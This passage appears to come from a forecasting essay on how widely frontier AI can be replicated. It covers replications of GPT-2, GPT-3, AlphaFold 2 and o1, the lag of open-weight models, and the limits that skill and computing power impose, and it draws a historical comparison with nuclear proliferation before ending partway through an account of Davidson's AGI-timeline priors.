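| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | Mainly two people | Donated, about 30% of GPT-3's FLOP | 20 months | Worse |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B | 11 people at Meta | About $6 million | 23 months | Equal |
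| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | 32 authors | 64 chips for four weeks | 7 months | Close |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | 34 authors | About 50,000 chip-hours | Over a year | Equal |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 18 core contributors | About 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months | Equal on reasoning tasks |

### Two attempts at GPT-2

OpenAI said that releasing the data behind GPT-2 was too risky, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown graduate students who had never worked on language models, rebuilt the data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They trained a model of the same size as the original, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On most test sets its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was similar to GPT-2's. In *OpenGPT-2*,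 they and their colleagues argued that holding a model back works only if copying it takes rare expertise, and concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2".

Two people's success is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since they took their code and most of their settings from Grover, an existing model of similar design. They were also not typical programmers, since both had gone on to doctoral study by 2023. But neither had a doctorate in 2019, so a filter that required one would have excluded them.

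Connor Leahy, the undergraduate in Munich, had taught himself machine learning and had never used Google's chips or a Transformer, the kind of network GPT-2 is. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that the project took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money.

Leahy announced a successful replication, then retracted it. His own tests had included text from the training data, and he had used measures he didn't understand. With OpenAI's help he measured the model properly, and his *Addendum* gives its perplexity on three test sets as 44, 109 and 202, against 19, 9 and 37 for GPT-2. He doubted that the model generated text as well as the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. A lack of computing power can't explain the failure, because he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. Leahy attributed it to details of the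 training set-up and thought he could fix them, but decided not to continue.

One success in two attempts is compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Even the success is less certain than it looks, because a model can match another at predicting text but not at other tasks. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes home-made models that predict text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but do worse after further training to follow instructions. Thomas suspected that OpenAI had trained its model on more data than is usual for its size.

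### The wait for a copy of GPT-3

Meta's OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3. Ben Cottier, who wrote the diffusion study for Rethink Priorities, estimated that the project took only 78 days, so Meta had not started for most of the delay. Waiting also made the job cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing, including experiments and false starts, cost a total of $49 million for GPT-3 (90% interval $15 million to $130 million) and $6 million for OPT-175B ($4 million to $10 million).

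Organisations that already cared about large language models moved faster. DeepMind had begun scaling up its own models before GPT-3 appeared, and it finished a better model, Gopher, within seven months. Google also had the money and the engineers, but took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier attributed the difference mainly to how much attention each company was paying to these models. A long delay can therefore mean that capable people were working on something else.

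EleutherAI, an independent research group that Leahy co-founded, tried to replicate GPT-3 but produced a smaller and weaker model, GPT-NeoX-20B, which it finished in January 2022. Two people did most of the work, and a cloud company, CoreWeave, donated the computing power. The group had no money of its own, so its failure is better evidence about budgets than about skill. Leahy went from a broken copy of GPT-2 to a respectable 20-billion-parameter model in less than three years, though by then he had experienced colleagues.

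Two months later, DeepMind published a finding that would have helped. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind's researchers found that smaller models trained on more text make better use of computation. By their formula, a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would predict text as well as GPT-3 for 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third as much. It would also be smaller than the model EleutherAI had just trained, so Cottier judged that EleutherAI could now match GPT-3 if it collected enough text.

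Cottier used this to forecast how many more organisations would build GPT-3-like models, which about ten had done by August 2022. He expected roughly 100 more within two years if money were the only obstacle, but lowered that to 20 to allow for the shortage of skilled people. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) allows a rough check. It lists 32 models of all kinds above 10^23 FLOP by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus another 94 that probably qualify. The largest models average 2.75 per developer. If the ratio were the same for all of them, the increase would correspond to between 35 and 69 developers, some of whom had built such models before. This estimate is too crude to show whether 20 or 100 was the better forecast, but the order of magnitude looks right.

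### AlphaFold 2 before and after publication

AlphaFold 2 is the most informative case, because one team tried to match it before DeepMind published its methods and another did so afterwards.

DeepMind presented the program in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in predicting protein structures. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, tested whether academics could get similar accuracy. They worked from DeepMind's outline of five design features at the contest, without a paper to follow. They tried many combinations of these features and added one of their own, in which the network processes the protein's sequence, the distances between its parts and its three-dimensional shape at the same time.

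The result, RoseTTAFold, came out in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. Epoch AI read the scores off a published chart and found averages of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. It also estimated that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap in scores, including a shortage of computer memory that limited the size of their models.

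The group behind RoseTTAFold had come second at CASP14, so it was probably the academic team best placed to reproduce AlphaFold 2, but its model was still less accurate. Many of the paper's 32 authors probably contributed experiments on particular proteins instead of building the network.

OpenFold closed the gap with far more help, because DeepMind had by then published the design and a working program, though not the training code or all of the training data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, reproduced the design exactly, wrote the missing code and rebuilt the data. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes those data, reports that OpenFold averaged 73.8 in the 2022 contest and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Training ran on 44 chips, which implies that it took about seven weeks.

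OpenFold also depended on the system it was copying. About 270,000 of its training examples were structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted, because generating them independently would have cost too much. The number of groups that could match AlphaFold 2 also depends on how strictly one defines a match. OpenFold reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 3% of the training time, so many more groups could afford a fairly good copy than an exact one.

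### Four months from o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China's o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* reports that Moonshot AI released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Two companies therefore achieved comparable results without OpenAI publishing its method. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) attributes the performance of such models to clever engineering, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and a design that uses only part of the network for each word.

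The four months cover only the last stage of the work. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a conventional language model it had released a month earlier. V3 was already close to the best closed models of its type, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*. A team without such a model would have needed much longer. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek may have been more than four months behind.

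Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 about ten times as much, although it calls the figure for o1 speculative. The estimate for R1 would explain why DeepSeek is missing from the list of developers with models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within two weeks of o1's announcement.

Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote that some Chinese companies began building general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to approach the best open models. This is stronger evidence than R1 for a large pool of people who can develop advanced AI, because these companies had no comparable model to start from, although Lambert was writing about those that succeeded.

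### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models tracks how fast followers catch up. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

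*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. The longer lag is probably closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures compare released models, and would be larger if closed developers had better models they had not released.

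SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found in August 2026 that the time open models take to match the first closed model of a generation has halved with each generation. Open models could still trail the latest closed models by a steady three or four months, because closed developers keep improving their models after the first release.

A short lag behind the leading models is weak evidence that many people can develop advanced AI. It shows how quickly the best follower catches up, and that follower could be a single company. Open weights do let more people adapt an advanced model, but fewer than the word "open" implies. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 38 H100 chips.

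### Is the know-how already widespread?

Oliver Sourbut, a computer scientist, argued in an April 2025 memo, later adapted into an essay, that practically anyone may be able to build powerful AI soon after somebody first does. Computing power gets cheaper, and AI techniques spread quickly because they tend to be simple once somebody has found them. Sourbut also made the bolder claim that much of the know-how for AGI may already be widespread. On this view, most engineering-minded people who trail the frontier do so only because they lack the capital for computing power and the intent to build AGI.

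The claim assumes that few plausible designs remain. To make an AI work coherently for long periods, for example, a developer might have it summarise what has happened so far, let it store and look up notes, train it on longer tasks, or combine several of these methods. Sourbut reports seeing a plausible path to general AI by 2021 and considers later advances, such as reasoning models, broadly predictable. Sourbut grants that the path was not a finished design and that nobody could have built AGI on the first try, even with enough money.

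That concession matters because six candidate methods allow 63 combinations, and testing each with 1% of the computing power of a full training run would take 63% of the computing power of a full run. Small tests can also mislead, because some methods help only at large scale. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if they already knew the recipe.

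Leahy's attempt at GPT-2 is a counterexample to the claim that capable people lack only capital and intent. He had the chips and the motivation, but the model was still bad. His later work with EleutherAI suggests that he lacked practice, which he gained within a few years. A more defensible version of Sourbut's claim is that many engineers could learn to build leading models if they had the computing power and time to make mistakes. Most of DeepSeek's staff seem to have learned this way.

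Copying a system is also easier than inventing it, and the AlphaFold 2 case suggests how much easier. The academics who built RoseTTAFold had clearly lost to DeepMind in the same contest. Seven months later they had a far better program, after learning that such accuracy was possible and roughly what the winning design looked like. More teams can therefore reproduce a system than could have discovered it. This doesn't refute Sourbut's argument, which is about what happens after the first AGI exists, but it means forecasters can't use rates of reproduction to estimate when the first one will arrive.

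Unreported failures are more damaging, because they affect followers too. Cottier first knew of two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, one of which had succeeded. When he asked Leahy about others, he learned of two more projects and judged that neither had replicated it, which lowered the success rate from one in two to one in four. Most teams have little reason to publish a bad model, and Leahy's became a documented failure only because he had announced it as a success. Nobody knows how many students have tried something similar and given up without reporting it.

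It is also hard to tell how well followers would do without the leaders' help. OpenGPT-2 relied on published code, and OpenFold relied on a published design and AlphaFold 2's predictions. Language model developers can use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI estimates that this can cut the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and that it works less well for small models. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, one with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics contest, close to R1's 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%.

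Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains of its Kimi K3 model and credits its own design. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro supports this denial because it improved on K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. This is some evidence, but Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier or from other companies' models. In Sourbut's view, distillation and published research speed followers up but are not required. The cases in the table cannot test this, because every team had at least one of the two.

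### AI agents and the skill filter

If AI agents can do the technical work, training and experience may stop limiting who can build a model. For small models this has largely happened. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes code published in 2024 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The code trains the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes on a server with eight chips, for about $20. Karpathy's later project nanochat trains a small chatbot for about $100. In 2026 Karpathy added autoresearch, which also automates the experiments. The user mainly writes instructions for an agent, which changes the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and repeats the process.

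Karpathy's $20 run trains 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, which takes about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP by the formula above. A frontier training run of 10^25 FLOP is 1.3 million times larger. At the same price per operation, it would cost about $27 million, and the same server would need 230 years to finish it, so a developer has to spread the work over thousands of chips and keep them running together for months. An agent or its user can't learn how to do that from five-minute experiments on a small model.

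The companies with the best agents still rely on people. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure doesn't measure how skilled those people need to be. Google DeepMind's staff are mostly experts, and some of their work on these changes may be routine checking that a less skilled person could do. But steering also includes deciding which experiment to run next, which is close to the skill Luan looked for in his 150 people.

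In September, Lambert (2026) interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain did not see strong published evidence that companies were about to automate the whole job of an AI researcher. He was most struck that OpenAI's researchers had been doubling their spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, every month. He took this as a sign that they found it valuable, but noted that some of them may have switched from ChatGPT.

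Even if agents removed the skill filter, computing power would still limit the pool. If agents raised the number of people with the skill from 1,000 to a million, but only 5,000 had access to enough computing power, the upper limit would rise only fivefold, to 5,000. Agents also run on chips, so someone who uses them in place of experienced colleagues needs more computing power, and the companies with the most computing power can run the most agents.

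## Nuclear weapons as a historical comparison

Nuclear weapons are an older case in which skill was not the only limit. Knowledge of how to design them spread widely, yet only nine states have them today. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) attributes this to the visibility of large nuclear facilities and the difficulty of acquiring fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Other scholars put more weight on the choices of governments that could have built a bomb but did not. An experiment and a set of forecasts from the 1960s help separate these explanations.

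### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, asked newly qualified physicists to design one using only unclassified sources. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could do it. Analysts then used "Nth country" to mean whichever state would get the bomb next.

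David Dobson and David Pipkorn began that spring. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had recent doctorates in physics. The laboratory had planned for one year, but National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records, reports that the project took three years and about three person-years of work. The physicists could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer through a facial expression.

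The project ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", and nobody built the device. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, later told the physicists that their design would have produced an explosion of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The physicists considered the design credible without a real test.

The physicists were reproducing an existing invention, so they knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published research to draw on. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

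That is still a large class. If the country had 10,000 such physicists (an invented figure), the top quarter could form about 830 teams of three. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 1 in 40, so between about 20 and all 830 of those teams might have succeeded.

A country needs more than a design to build a nuclear weapon. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country would supply laboratories and factories. According to an appendix to their report, producing fissile material would be the major expense. The plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees.

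### The forecasts of 1963

US President John F. Kennedy warned in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nations with the bomb. In fact, there were six nuclear powers by 1970 and seven by 1975, counting Israel, which built its bomb in secret.

Kennedy was describing what might happen if negotiators failed to agree on a nuclear test ban. They agreed on a partial ban later that year, so the gap between 20 and seven is not simply a forecasting error.

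*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces the warning to a secret memo that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara rated each country's ability and motivation separately. The table gives his ratings for the eight countries he thought could test a bomb within six years, and for Egypt (then the United Arab Republic).

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation | What happened |
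|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Built one in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Never built one |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
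| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Never built one |

Ability alone was a poor predictor of which countries would build a bomb. Canada was closer to a bomb than any country except China, but never built one. Motivation was a better predictor. Of the three countries whose motivation was rated above "moderate", the two with the ability to build a bomb did so. India is the only other country in the table that built one, ten years after China's first test.

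US intelligence agencies assessed the same question that June. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) lists eight countries, besides France and the three established powers, with the resources to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Lavoy, who had only a censored copy, presumed that these were the eight countries McNamara expected to acquire them. The fuller text lists Canada and Italy instead of McNamara's Australia and South Africa. The table above shows the CIA's eight.

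The analysts didn't treat this list as a forecast. They believed only China had started a weapons programme, thought Israel would probably try, and expected no widespread proliferation over the decade. They wrote that political and military considerations would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. Two of the eight countries had the bomb within ten years, and India tested one in the eleventh year.

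Many experts outside government did assume that countries able to build nuclear weapons would build them. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had made them. But Canada had not, although it had been able to since 1957, according to a 1962 book by Leonard Beaton and John Maddox. Healey got a rate of 100% because he counted only the countries that had already shown their ability by building a bomb.

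Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of such forecasts. Three of the lists that Yusuf describes appear below with the 1963 estimate.

| List | Countries named | Those that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 able to build one within five years | France, China, India |
| US intelligence, 1963 | 8 able to build one within ten years | China, Israel, India |
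| Beaton, 1966 | 24 that might have one by 1995 | Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and the incentive | Pakistan, South Africa |

On each of the four lists, between 8% and 38% of the countries ever built a nuclear weapon. The lists overlap, so these are not four independent tests. They also left out some countries that did build one. The National Planning Association, an American research group, named 26 countries, 14 of which lacked either the specialists or the money, but it left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

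### Why most able countries did not build one

The richest candidates could afford to build a small number of bombs. The CIA estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, and West Germany had already spent about $385 million on civilian nuclear research. A force large enough to worry the Soviet Union would cost far more. France had spent $2.5 billion by the end of 1962, at least two-thirds of it on work with military uses. The CIA's analysts expected such sums to deter most European governments, which had little use for a token force.

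Egypt wanted nuclear weapons, but a lack of material and industry stopped it from building them. It also asked the Soviet Union and China for weapons, and both refused. Canada, by contrast, mined more uranium than any other non-communist country except the United States, and its reactors were already producing plutonium. The analysts wrote that Canada had chosen not to build nuclear weapons.

The effect of treaties is harder to isolate. India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired the bomb after declining to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, but comparing them with the countries that joined would exaggerate the treaty's effect, because governments that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, compares the early treaty to a picket fence and gives more credit to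 the export controls and inspections that followed India's test in 1974. Only three more states have built the bomb since then, though the United States was also promising to protect allies that went without one.

Robichaud and Yusuf both put the most weight on intent. Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb, and Yusuf blames the early pessimism partly on forecasters who looked at technology instead of intent. This is compatible with the emphasis on fissile material, because the two explanations apply to different countries. Material and industry help explain why the agencies listed only eight candidates in 1963, but not why five of the eight never built a bomb.

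Forecasters can't simply replace ability with intent, however, because intent is hard to observe and can change. Sweden ran a secret weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), and American analysts in 1957 gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb. In 1964, American analysts predicted India's bomb but not Israel's, according to the title of the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*.

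The alarming forecasts also influenced the outcome, and without them there might have been more nuclear states. The US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and the superpowers later made one.

### Tacit knowledge

Frank told his audiences that many people after the war had believed the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) builds a theory on this point, using "tacit knowledge" to mean skill that people acquire by practice and that written descriptions don't fully convey. The paper argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have "uninvented"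 nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original invention.

Their evidence includes the wartime Manhattan Project. They recount in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

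The Nth Country Experiment shows that designing a nuclear weapon took less tacit knowledge than one might expect, but it did not test production. Three people with no weapons experience, isolated from anyone who had it, produced a credible design. Their report apparently contained enough detail for a machine shop to work from, but no machine shop tried, and engineering was the part that had surprised the scientists at Los Alamos.

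Some countries did go on to produce weapons. American analysts thought in 1966 that South Africa would need substantial outside help, but Lavoy writes that they underestimated what it could do alone. South Africa began a crash programme in 1973 and made six weapons. A determined government can evidently acquire the skill, at least if it already has an advanced nuclear industry. But Yusuf finds that foreign assistance was a major factor in the bomb's long-term spread. That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's theory if the helpers passed on skills along with equipment and material.

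Tacit knowledge is also only one of many requirements for building nuclear weapons. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists others, including fissile material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A state that fails may lack any of these, and there are too few cases to tell how often a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions.

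Leahy's failed attempt to replicate GPT-2 suggests that training large models takes practice too. But when the models are small, an AI developer can correct mistakes far more cheaply than a weapons programme can.

### Comparing fissile material with computing power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, arguing that computing power largely determines what a model can do. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used and performance on standard tests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium, but points out that chips carry out the process. On that view, chips are more like enrichment equipment than uranium.

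Chips are much easier to get than fissile material. Companies sell and rent them openly, and Tencent could arrange access to 15,000 in Japan with an ordinary commercial contract. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. Even if computing power correlated perfectly with performance, the number of chips needed for a given ability could still change. McNamara worried that nuclear weapons might become two to five times cheaper, and the cost of training a model to a given standard may fall by that much in a single year.

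A bigger difference is that software can be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights. Someone who steals the blueprint for a bomb still has to produce the fissile material, but an open-weight model is a finished product that needs only enough chips to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro runs on dozens of chips, while training a frontier model takes thousands.

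The commercial rewards differ as well. A country could have nuclear power stations without building a bomb, so Canada and Sweden gave up little income by abstaining. An AI company that decides against building a frontier model gives up the revenue from selling it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also expects AI's most common uses to be commercial. Of the eight countries able to build a bomb in 1963, three built one. The share of organisations that build a frontier model once they can is probably higher, because the reluctance that held back the other five is weaker when the product makes money.

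In Asterisk, Robichaud still sees a useful parallel, because inspectors can locate large computing clusters much as they locate enrichment plants. But they can't easily tell whether someone is using a cluster for harmful purposes.

Forecasters can draw opposite lessons from this history, depending on whether their reference class is people able to design a nuclear weapon or states that have built one. Livermore's three beginners suggest that many people could have designed one in the 1960s, and presumably more could now. But only ten states have built one in eight decades. Kincade, in a paper for the US Air Force, notes that nuclear testing and deployment slowed in recent decades even as nuclear knowledge became more available. A forecaster who had multiplied the growing number of capable physicists by a fixed base rate would have predicted that testing and deployment would speed up.

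The number of people who could design a nuclear weapon mattered so little because a design was useless without factories, a large budget and a government that wanted the weapon. Someone adapting an open-weight model needs none of these, since the developer has already paid for the training, so the number of people with the necessary skills is the more relevant reference class. Training a frontier model still takes a large budget and thousands of chips, so the number of states that built a bomb is the closer comparison there, adjusted upward because AI also offers commercial rewards.

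## AI researchers as trials in a forecast of AGI

Multiplying a growing number of physicists by a fixed base rate would have given a bad forecast of nuclear testing. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can also start from the number of people working on it, without assuming a fixed rate. Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* lowers the estimated chance of success after every failure.

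Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year this person learned only how many AI researchers there were, how much computing power they used, and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson's central estimate was that this person should assign an 8% chance to AGI by the end of 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. Davidson meant the figure as a starting point for people to adjust using what they know about what AI systems can do.

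### The update rule

The method extends a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a puzzle about the sunrise. The puzzle is to find the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at first, the probability of success on the next trial after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

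A forecast of AGI can treat each year of research as a trial. All 64 trials from 1957 to 2020 failed, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance from 2021 to 2036. But the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which are absurdly high for such an ambitious goal.

Davidson therefore made four inputs explicit. The trial is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the first trial succeeds, as judged before anyone has tried. The start date is the point from which failures count. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how strongly they count. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

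1/(1/f + n/v).

For most of the report, v is 1, so the rule becomes 1/(n + 1/f). With f = 1/300, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen 300 trials, one of which succeeded, and each real failure adds one more trial.

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364. The chance of failing in every year to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

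because everything else cancels. The chance of AGI is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%. An explainer, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), starts a year later, with 65 failed years and 15 still to come, which gives 15/379, or 4.0%. For k future trials, the general formula is

k/(1/f + n + k − 1).

In this example, 64 years of failure lowered the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson concluded that past failure is a weak reason to think AGI is far off. To get a forecast near 1%, someone must have expected AGI to be extremely hard from the start.

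The choice of v also makes little difference within a reasonable range. If f is 1/100, then 100 failures reduce the chance of success on the next trial to 1 in 200 when v is 1, to 1 in 110 when v is 10, and to 1 in 1,100 when v is 0.1. Davidson found the reduction implausibly small when v is 10 and implausibly large when v is 0.1, and preferred values from 0.5 to 1. With f = 1/300, using a v of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

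An early start date can lower the forecast a lot, but only if every year counts equally. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and starting the count in 5000 BC cuts the forecast to 0.2%. But ancient technology advanced very slowly, so when Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the forecast was 3.1%.

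### Choosing the first-trial probability

The forecast depends most on f. Davidson chose its value by comparing reference classes, giving the most weight to ambitious technologies. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists successes from several fields. For example, physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, but the first nuclear power plant was running by 1951. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and generated 80% of America's power by 1860. The successes took 78 years on average, which would suggest an f between 1/100 and 1/50.

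Davidson lowered this to 1/300, partly because AGI may be harder than the listed achievements and partly because those achievements were all known to have succeeded when they were chosen. The lower value implies a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort.

Another weakness of the list is that its durations depend on the endpoints Davidson chose. The 148 years for steam run from 1712 until it supplied 80% of America's power, which nobody in 1712 was aiming for. A better reference class would contain the goals that scientific fields declared at the outset, including those they never reached. Davidson suggested compiling one as future work.

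The other classes mostly limit how high f can be. Davidson counted two past developments that transformed work and society as AGI might, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. If such developments occur in proportion to technological progress, the chance of one in 1957 was between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130. AGI is only one possible development of this kind, so its chance must be lower. Applying the method to other ambitious technologies also limits f. If ten such projects all had an f much above 1/100, a forecaster would have to expect implausibly many to succeed within a decade. For comparison, mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures a year.

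Davidson settled on a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9%. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

### From calendar years to researchers

So far, a year in which a hundred people work on AI counts as much as a year in which a hundred thousand do. To account for the growing effort, Davidson redefined a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, the years of work that all AI researchers have done to date. The next trial takes 1,000 researcher-years when the total is 100,000, and 10,000 when the total is a million.

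Treating each researcher-year as a trial would be simpler, but Davidson rejected the idea because, in a field that grows exponentially, most of the probability would fall within a short period, and even after 1,000 years of failure, a forecaster would be as confident of success in the next year as before.

The percentage version follows from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. In the model, technology improves at the rate

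dA/dt = δ L A^φ,

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder. In the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is below 1. Solving the equation then makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years. If φ is 0.5, for example, each 1% increase in R improves technology by about 2%.

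Davidson also assumed that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. It follows that each 1% increase in researcher-years also has a constant chance of producing it. The economic evidence doesn't establish this assumption, which Davidson chose because the effort AGI requires is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Davidson derived the first-trial probability for the new trial definition from the calendar-year probability, by requiring both definitions to give the same forecast if the number of AI researchers had grown at a typical rate. That rate was 4.3% a year, the average growth in the number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. With faster growth, each year contains more trials.

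A year of steady growth at rate g is worth ln(1 + g)/ln(1.043) typical years. At Davidson's preferred 11%, it is worth about 2.5. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 failures, and the following 16 years count as 40 trials. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

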